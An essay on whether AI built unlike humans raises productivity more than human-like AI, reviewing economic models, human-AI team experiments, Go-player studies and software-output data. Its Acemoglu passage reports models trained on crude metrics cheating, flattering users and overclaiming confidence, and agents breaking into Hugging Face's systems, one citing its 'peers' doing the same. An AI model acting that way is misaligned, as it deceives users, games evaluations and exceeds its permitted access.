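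They also reply to the common objections that models sometimes make things up and that they need far more examples than children do. People also have false memories and assert them confidently, they argue, and a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected the comparison with people in a comment at Daily Nous. Knowing that an answer came from an unaided human is part of our evidence, so the same answer from a machine need not support the same conclusion, as the exam calculation above illustrates. Maudlin added that an enormous table of stored answers could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent. This shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but it is a poor explanation of the Erdős results, because proofs that hadn't been found yet couldn't have been stored in a table.

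Chen and his colleagues have the most trouble explaining why models do so much better on exams than on assignments in the same subject. Models score zero on the legal tasks in GDPx, although a person who knew as much law as these models appear to know would very likely complete some of them. Chen and his colleagues could reply that most people would also score zero, and nobody concludes that those people lack general intelligence. That is a good defence against a demand for expertise in everything, but it doesn't explain the models' scores, because most people don't know much law.

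Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets his standard of matching most human experts on most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. That standard excludes physical work and much of what most jobs involve. He calls the current state "jagged AGI" and thinks the remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. For example, he asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next included a childish game about ringing bells. The model also explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

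Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, also asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas and settled on a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning, then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before the model tried to run the business, the part most models failed in CEO-Bench.

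The phrase "jagged AGI" fits these results, but it also fits almost any mixture of strengths and weaknesses, so it can't be used to predict where the next failure will be. Mollick suggests more specifically that the weak points are now taste and judgement, which is easier to test. thezvi gives this some support, describing GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom" because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. At Every, a company of 30 people that tries new models on its own work, nobody who tested Astra switched to it. Both accounts are impressions rather than controlled tests.

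Mitchell's view explains the failures better than the successes. Contaminated benchmarks and lucky shortcuts can't explain new proofs or larger donations. She accepts that AI has helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, but questions whether success at one task is a reason to expect success at the next. In The Yale Review, she also presents the view that language models are more like libraries or the printing press than individual minds, since they give people access to knowledge that others have accumulated. This comparison fits a chatbot that answers factual questions, but it fits poorly with a system that writes six games for an undocumented keyboard.

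Several once-popular examples of AI failure became outdated within two years. One commenter at Daily Nous recalled that chatbots used to be unable to do arithmetic. The best score on ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles was 3.0% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 95.8%. On ARC-AGI-3's games, it scored 100% with the harness that preserves its reasoning and 70.3% with the standard one. But some weaknesses come back. Mowshowitz thought models had stopped misunderstanding what users wanted until he tried GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer failures are also harder to detect, because a reader who doesn't know Auden's criticism would have no reason to question the model's account of his poems.

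## Would AI built to be unlike humans raise productivity more?

AI that can do things no person can may well add more value than AI that only speeds up part of the work people already do. But AI that could do all human work might raise output more than either, because the amount of work people can do would no longer limit production. Economists disagree about whether and when that could happen.

### The Turing Trap

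In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson criticises the aim of building human-like AI, which imitates what people can do. The aim goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson argues that imitation leads to automation, in which a machine does what a worker did. He wants more augmentation, in which a machine lets a worker do more or do something new.

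Brynjolfsson argues that augmentation creates far more total value than automation. He imagines that Daedalus, the mythical Greek inventor, built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to chanting over the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but their health and living standards would have been nowhere near ours, because most of the value created since has come from goods and services that did not exist then. He also imagines Jeff Bezos replacing the cashiers in ordinary bookshops with robots. That would have cut costs a little, whereas Amazon created a new kind of shop with a far larger selection, customer reviews and round-the-clock service.

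Brynjolfsson accepts that the Greeks' labour productivity, their output per hour of work, would have approached infinity because almost nobody would have been working. His claim is therefore about an economy's total output rather than productivity in the textbook sense.

The Greek example depends on a list of tasks that never changes. Machines that matched the Greeks at everything could also have done Daedalus's job and invented new goods. The example shows the limits of automating a fixed set of jobs, but an AI that could do whatever people can do would not face those limits.

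History also supports Brynjolfsson less clearly than he suggests. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that 87% of productivity growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950. They measure productivity as output per unit of labour and capital combined. But they count a GPS-guided tractor as a better way to till the soil, a task farmers have always done, so their model leaves little room for new tasks. They also asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

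### How much a partial speed-up can add

Suppose a unit of output takes one hour of work, and AI makes a share s of that work k times faster. The faster part now takes s/k hours, and the rest still takes 1 − s. Output per hour therefore rises by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run when they speed up part of it. If AI does half the work ten times faster, the whole job gets done 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82, times as fast. The speedup can never exceed 2, however fast the AI becomes, because the other half of the work still takes as long as before.

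| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | None |

If an AI does half the work ten times faster, making it 100 times faster would add only 9% to output. If it did 90% of the work, still ten times faster, output would nearly triple. An AI with uneven abilities can therefore raise productivity more by becoming competent at its weakest tasks than by improving further where it is already superhuman.

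### Capabilities that no worker had

Kevin Kelly believes that AI's value lies in thinking differently from humans. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, Kelly (2015) wrote that our most important thinking machines will be "those that think what we can't think". He expects we will probably need other kinds of mind to explain dark matter and quantum gravity. In 2017, he suggested tackling some of the hardest problems in business and science by first inventing a new mode of thought, then combining it with our own.

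The speed-up formula calculates how much time a machine saves on work people already do. If no person could do a task, there is no time to save and the machine's output is entirely new, so the formula sets no limit on the value of such a machine.

Suppose a worker produces goods worth $50 an hour. Speeding up half of that work can never raise output above $100 an hour. If AI makes possible a new service worth $300 for each hour of human work it requires, an hour spent on that service produces six times as much value as the old work did.

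But the $300 is also a maximum. People may need that hour to explain the service to customers, check the results or get permission to act on them, even if the AI did its own part a thousand times faster. The price would probably fall too, as more firms offered the service.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix, a calculation on a table of numbers. Computers can do this very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A lack of equipment can also limit what a new capability achieves. Kelly (2017) argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

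Kelly also expected driverless cars to be valuable because they would not drive like people, who are easily distracted. But such a car still replaces a human driver. Designing AI to think differently from people therefore doesn't guarantee that it will augment them, and Kelly's recommendation differs from Brynjolfsson's.

### If AI could do all the work

The ceiling in the speed-up formula doubles each time the share of work left to people halves, and it disappears as s approaches 1. This is the best argument against concentrating on AI with unusual abilities. An AI that could do everything people do would take over the human tasks that limit the value of new capabilities. It wouldn't have to think like a person, and it could have abilities that no person has.

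*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that AI that can broadly replace human labour could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times as fast as today. An economy can use its output to build more machines, but it can't build more workers. If AI systems could do the workers' jobs, the economy could expand its workforce by building more of them. Higher output would then pay for more machines, AI workers and research, which would raise output again.

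Erdil and Besiroglu also checked whether AI workers would be cheap enough for explosive growth. They combined 2023 chip prices with an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, and arrived at about $15,000 per AI worker. In their model, that is cheap enough if the economy invests about a fifth of its output, which is not unusual. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. They left out the cost of robots.

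They then calculated how much output could rise if people kept some of the tasks. The result depends on how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, production needs every task in fixed proportions, just as each bus needs one driver. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra output from one task helps somewhat but can never fully replace another. Suppose AI performs its tasks in unlimited amounts, and people and other resources move to the remaining share f. Output then rises by a factor of:

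f^(−1/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0, this is 1/f, the ceiling in the table above. When σ is 0.5, it is 1/f², which raises the ceiling from 2 to 4 if people keep half the tasks, and from 10 to 100 if they keep a tenth. A hundredfold increase within 17 years would mean growth of at least 30% a year, but the same increase over a century would mean less than 5% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they had no good estimate of f and that AI could not really perform tasks in unlimited amounts. They also took their range for σ from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti's analysis suggests that those studies may overstate σ between tasks, because firms can replace labour by automating more tasks even when one task is a poor substitute for another. A lower σ would lower the ceiling. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation and explosive growth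 this century at about even.

### Whether the last human tasks will disappear

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output "weak links". In their simulations, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, which means the model stops being realistic before then. Even in that scenario, growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

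*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes several earlier models with similar bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. In a blog reply to Jones, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

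Theory alone can't settle whether any weak links will remain. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as they accumulate data and eventually take over every task. The proof concerns the very long run, so it doesn't show whether this would take decades or centuries. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical tasks could remain bottlenecks. If production depends on even one physical task that machines can never do, human labour will still be necessary, however much computing power is available.

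AI research has bottlenecks too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the same formula for the most research that people and AI could do with unlimited computing power. As AI takes over more research tasks, the pace increasingly depends on the tasks left to humans. Progress can also slow if AI systems become more capable without becoming cheaper to run, because there will be too few automated researchers.

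The tasks most valuable to automate may also be the hardest. Brynjolfsson notes that machines can etch millions of transistors onto a piece of silicon but struggle to comfort a baby or pick the ripest blueberry. In 2018, he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. AI can do far more now, but it still fails most long professional assignments. As long as AI can't do some essential tasks, a new capability could be worth more than another attempt to automate them.

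### Wages and power

Brynjolfsson's claims about wages and power could be true even if full automation produced the most output. He argues that automation tends to reduce the value of the labour it replaces, whereas augmentation gives workers more of the gains. Jet engines, for instance, let each pilot carry far more passengers, but demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots.

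He argues that workers' power depends on who controls knowledge. An employer can't own what is in a worker's head, so workers whose knowledge is indispensable can demand higher pay and a say in decisions. Once that knowledge is in machines, a few owners can control it. A government could still share out the wealth, but people whose work was no longer needed would have little power to stop it from changing its mind, which is the trap Brynjolfsson's title refers to.

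Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, reply that automating one person's task can augment many other people. They adapted a model by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, in which production requires two tasks and only specialists can do the first one well. Their argument works as follows, with invented numbers:

1. There are three workers, one of whom is a specialist. The specialist does both tasks and produces one unit a day, worth $100. Competition among firms for scarce specialists can push the specialist's pay as high as $100. The other two earn $60 each working for themselves.
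2. AI takes over the specialist task, so all three workers can spend the whole day on the other one. Each could then produce two units, but dividing the job between a person and a machine wastes 40%, which leaves 1.2 units worth $120.
3. The AI costs $30 per unit, or $36. If firms compete for workers, each worker can earn the remaining $84.

The specialist may lose $16 a day, but the other two gain $24 each. If all the workers were specialists, as Acemoglu assumed, AI would produce less value per worker than the workers did alone. Firms would not adopt it, but they could still hold down pay by threatening to.

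Most London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Navigation apps automated that skill and reduced taxi drivers' wages, but let millions of other people drive for companies such as Uber. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI that diagnoses illnesses to have a similar effect, perhaps reducing demand for doctors while allowing nurses and pharmacists to do more.

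Augmentation can also increase inequality. Computers and the internet gave people new abilities, but well-educated workers benefited most, while many middle-income clerical jobs disappeared. Who gains depends more on whose skills the technology replaces and whose it makes more useful than on whether engineers chose to imitate people or build something new.

Ide and Talamàs (2024) show in *The Turing Valley* that even making AI better at what people do best can raise wages. In their model, machines try each problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to people, whose time is scarce. A person's wage depends on the share of those problems they can solve. Suppose machines pass on 100 problems, of which people can solve 40. Better AI might solve 10 of those 40 and 40 of the 60 that people can't solve. People would then receive only 50 problems but solve 30, so their success rate would rise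 from 40% to 60%. If the AI instead solved 20 of the 40 and only 10 of the 60, the rate would fall to 29%.

This works only if people can't easily build on a machine's partial solutions. If they can, they already solve the problems that better AI would take over, so better AI would lower wages. Which case is more realistic depends partly on how well people and AI work together in practice.

Neither reply fully answers Brynjolfsson's concern about power. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains, and Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful, which lets workers receive the gains.

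### Acemoglu's case for specialised AI

Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, now argues for specialised AI on different grounds. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026), he blames recent AI failures on training with crude measures of success, such as user approval or benchmark scores, which teaches models to score well by cheating, flattering users or sounding too confident. He cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent justified continuing partly on the grounds that its "peers" were doing the same.

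He suspects that general-purpose models make this problem worse. When developers train a model for legal work, they adjust the same parameters it uses for everything else, so each new skill may distort the others. He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes. He proposes building applications for particular fields, each with simpler and more carefully chosen measures of success. If a model trained for legal work did nothing else, flaws from its training would not affect other fields.

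Acemoglu acknowledges that nobody can be sure this happens inside the models. Benchmark scores in different fields have tended to rise together, which is some evidence against serious damage to other skills. But most benchmarks would not detect flattery or cheating. Specialisation might reduce the harm but not prevent it, since a legal model could still learn to impress its graders with false claims.

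Specialised AI could also lead to the Turing Trap. A system that does only legal work could still replace lawyers. Several specialised systems could together cover as much work as one general system, but if people had to pass work between them, those people would become a new bottleneck.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Another reason to prefer unusual abilities is that extra intelligence of the human kind may be worth little. The economist Noah Smith discusses several versions of this idea in his newsletter, Noahpinion. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further work makes little difference. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance limits performance at many tasks, and that trained people are already close to the limit. They predict,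 for example, that AI will not forecast elections much better than trained people do.

Chance can limit how accurately anyone predicts an outcome. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who always guesses heads will be right 60% of the time, and a genius with the same information can do no better. But a machine that could measure the coin's speed and spin as it left the hand might predict individual tosses, so the limit depends on the available information as well as the task.

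Smith thinks AI could greatly increase productivity even if its intelligence never goes far beyond ours, because it has the advantages of a computer. It can process measurements from every sensor in a factory and suggest many small improvements that no single employee would notice. It might also control things that are too complex for people to describe with simple laws, such as turbulent air. These examples support Kelly's view that AI is valuable because it differs from us, although Smith presents them as possibilities and doesn't estimate how much they would raise productivity.

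Smith also points out that people can make copies of an AI system. A million copies of a system as capable as an ordinary worker would add a great deal of labour, even if the system had no ability that people lack. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument depends mainly on the number of such systems, so diminishing returns to intelligence would not refute it.

It is also unclear where returns diminish. Humans have practised talking to people for a very long time, yet Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, so people were apparently not close to the limit of persuasiveness. There may be less room to improve at forecasting elections, because a forecaster can't obtain information about events that haven't happened yet.

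## What do measured results say about combining unlike minds?

People and AI can do better together than either does alone if they make different mistakes and somebody can tell which of them is right. In experiments published up to mid-2023, AI improved people's work, but the combination did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. In more recent studies of software, AI greatly increased the amount of code people wrote but not the number of products they finished.

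### Why different mistakes help

Suppose an AI answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 80%. What they could gain by working together depends on how far their mistakes overlap. The table shows two possibilities for 100 questions:

| | Mistakes are unrelated | AI errs only where the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 80 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 10 |
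| Only the person right | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |

If an AI errs on 10% of questions, a person errs on 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 2%. A judge who always picks the right answer when either gives it would then score 98%. If the AI errs only where the person does, the same judge would score 90%, no better than the AI alone.

These figures are upper limits that assume a perfect judge. Such a judge, choosing between the person's answer and a coin toss, would also score 90%, because the coin would be right on half of the 20 questions the person gets wrong. A real judge has to decide whom to trust without knowing the answer. If their mistakes are unrelated, the AI and the person disagree on 26 questions, and the AI is right on 18 of them and the person on eight. A judge who sides with the person on four of those eight gains four points over the AI alone, but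 loses them again by siding with the person on four of the 18.

Differences between people and AI also make it harder for a person to judge the AI's work. People can often guess when a colleague will make a mistake because they find the same things difficult, but what people find difficult is a poor guide to when an AI with uneven abilities needs checking.

### Experiments with people and AI together

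*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
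|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

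They illustrate this with a study that gave people the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds from photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%.

If the mistakes were unrelated, someone who always chose the right answer when either the person or the AI had it would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People judging reviews did little better than guessing, so they had almost no basis for overruling the AI, and doing so lowered the score by four points. The bird result suggests that people and AI made different mistakes. If one side had made only mistakes that the other also made, choosing between their answers could not have raised the score above 81%.

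Many designers try to help people decide whom to trust by showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. On average, neither made a significant difference. Only three of the experiments settled in advance which parts of a task the AI would do, and their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but too uncertain to show a benefit.

The type of task also mattered. The average effect of combining was negative when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and positive when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The positive average was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly higher than the average for decisions. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something, which is now one of the main uses of AI.

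The results behind these averages vary widely between experiments, and the AI systems are old. The comparison is also slightly harsh on the combination, because the better of two noisy scores tends to overstate how good that side is. If the pattern still holds, giving people the final say will lower the score more often as AI improves, because the AI will more often be the better of the two.

### What Go players learned from AI

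People can also learn from an unlike mind and then work without it. Professional players of the board game Go have been able to do this since about 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves he found very unusual.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare a player's estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. By this measure, the quality of human play changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly once superhuman programs arrived.

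The researchers also found the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in their data. After 2016, players made these new moves sooner. The new moves also improved by about 1.11 points on the quality index, compared with 0.60 for other moves. Before superhuman AI, new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than familiar ones, and afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse.

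Players did more than memorise the programs' choices. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's preferred move, and the quality of those moves rose too. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, even though 99% of games had already reached new positions by move 21. The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of players without access to superhuman programs, because the programs reached the whole profession at about the same time. It therefore can't rule out other causes.

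Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found that one change in human style began before AlphaGo. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, they measured "tension", or how strongly the fate of one part of the board depends on other parts. Tension started rising after 2008, when much weaker programs were improving, and rose fastest after AlphaGo. It then settled close to the level in games between strong programs. Tension measures style rather than strength, so this result doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues.

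Learning from the same AI may also make people more alike. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier research in which players converged on fewer patterns. They also cite *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025), which used more than four centuries of professional games and found that openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo, then stabilised. If players adopt the programs' habits, they may also adopt some of the programs' blind spots, which would leave less to gain from combining players and programs.

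The best players can now beat a superhuman program when given a small head start. Lantz reports in *go lives* that Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, lost his first game against KataGo and won the next two with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely.

### Hypotheses that scientists would miss

The sociologists Jamshid Sourati and James Evans designed AI to generate ideas that scientists would not. They argue that researchers concentrate on recent discoveries and miss connections between fields that have few researchers in common. For example, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to blood thickness, while another group reported that fish oil thins blood. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and later experiments supported the idea.

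Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, describe an algorithm that looks for such connections between a material and a useful property, or between a drug and a disease:

1. It estimates how plausible a connection is from the way published papers use the two terms.
2. It traces the links between the two terms through shared papers and authors. A long path suggests that few scientists are in a position to think of the connection.
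3. It combines the two measures using a setting that runs from −1 to 1. Negative settings favour ideas that scientists are likely to have, and positive settings favour ideas they are likely to miss. At zero, only plausibility counts.

For most topics, Sourati and Evans gave the algorithm only papers published before 2001 and checked its suggestions against later discoveries. As they raised the setting, fewer suggestions appeared in later papers, and those that did usually took longer.

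AI that follows scientists closely can forecast their work well. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) tested two such methods on COVID-19 treatments and vaccines. Within a year, 36% to 38% of their suggestions had entered clinical trials, compared with 10% for a method that used only the text of papers. Such forecasts could speed up research, but scientists were already heading towards many of those ideas.

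The suggestions that nobody had pursued were harder to assess. For about 45% of the properties, the researchers could use physical theory or data on how proteins interact to estimate how promising the suggestions were. Average promise held up until the setting reached about 0.4, and in the cases they examined it rose above the average for published discoveries before falling. At the extreme setting, where the algorithm ignored plausibility, many suggestions were worthless.

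Sourati and Evans conclude that settings of 0.2 to 0.3 were the most consistently useful. That conclusion partly follows from their definition of success, which requires an idea to be both promising and beyond what scientists would soon pursue, so a setting that imitates scientists could hardly do well. The scores for promise alone are better evidence that ideas can differ from those scientists would pursue without being worse, but they come from calculations rather than laboratory tests.

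AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, often accurately enough to be useful in research. Biologists could already determine shapes in the laboratory, but a single protein could take months or years, and nobody could reliably work out a complex shape from the sequence alone. AlphaFold depended on their work, because it learned from the shapes they had already determined. Experiments like those in Vaccaro and colleagues' review would leave out much of its value, because they include only tasks that people and AI can each attempt alone.

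Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI that improves research to the compound microscope. A light bulb raises productivity until everyone has one, but a better method of making discoveries can keep raising it. They find signs that generative AI is such a method, based on case studies and indicators such as patents and company earnings calls. They do not measure how much it has raised productivity across the economy.

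### More code, but fewer finished products than expected

Studies of software development provide some of the best data on whether faster work leads to more output. The AI tools in these studies mostly do what programmers already did, so the results show how bottlenecks limit the gains from AI, but not whether AI with different abilities from programmers would be better.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double its engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

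AI probably didn't cause all of that increase, because output was also rising across the company for other reasons. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. In their main estimate, AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave average effects of only 14% to 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. They also regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it.

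The extra code soon overloaded the people who had to check it. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

AI was therefore increasingly checking code that AI had written. If an AI reviewer tends to overlook the same faults as the AI that wrote the code, it will catch fewer of them than an equally accurate human reviewer would. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written code did not seem to need more follow-up fixes. But those measures could miss faults that take longer to cause trouble.

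AI can even lengthen a process while making the average task shorter. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from producing work to verifying it, and that AI makes most tasks quicker but a few much slower. Suppose code changes reach a reviewer at random times, one an hour on average, and each takes 30 minutes to check. By a standard queueing formula, the average change waits 15 minutes for the reviewer. If AI cuts 90% of checks to 10 minutes but the other 10% take two and a half hours, the average check falls to 24 minutes. But the average wait rises to about 33 minutes because other changes pile up behind the slow ones, so the total time per change rises from 45 minutes to almost an hour.

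Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own:

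| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for human effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At that elasticity, the formula for maximum output gives a gain of about 2.5 times if people keep half the tasks.

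Developers chose whether to adopt these tools, and some may have done so just as they were starting a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined trials at three companies that gave a random subset of developers AI autocomplete, the earliest of these tools. Across 4,867 developers, those using it completed about 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Demirer and colleagues' estimate that autocomplete raised commits by 40% is compatible with that result, but no comparable trial supports their much larger estimates for agents.

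More software has not yet led to more use of software. Demirer and colleagues also examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Releases of new apps rose on most of these from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where AI could be more valuable.

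According to MIT Sloan, Demirer advises looking for where people spend too much of their time and seeing whether AI can help there. The same advice applies to AI with unusual abilities. A laboratory that can test only ten materials a year would gain little from thousands of suggestions by Sourati and Evans's algorithm, unless they were better than the ones it already had.

### What a direct comparison would need

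None of these studies directly tests whether AI built to be unlike people raises productivity more than AI built to imitate them. Sourati and Evans come closest by comparing human-like and unhuman settings of one algorithm, but they measure the promise of ideas rather than workers' output.

A fair test would need two AI systems that are equally accurate and cost the same to run. Otherwise, a difference in results might only show that one system was better. Developers would train one to reproduce people's judgements, including their typical mistakes, and the other to do well where people tend to fail. Researchers would measure how much each system's mistakes overlap with the workers' before assigning workers to the systems at random. They would also need to test the workers and both systems alone.

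The trial should mainly measure how much finished work of a fixed standard is produced per hour of human time, including time spent checking and correcting it. Counting drafts or lines of code would favour whichever system produced more material for others to review. The trial should also last for months, since the developers in He and colleagues' study gained more as they used AI longer.

The difference could be small even if the theory is right. In the opening example, people who worked with the unlike AI might rightly overrule it on four questions in 100 and wrongly on two, which would raise the score from 90% to 92%. Detecting that gain reliably would take about 3,200 decisions in each group, and more if each worker made many of them. Such a trial would leave out tasks that people can't do at all without AI. For those, researchers would have to measure the value of the results directly,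 such as by counting how many of the proposed materials work when a laboratory makes them.
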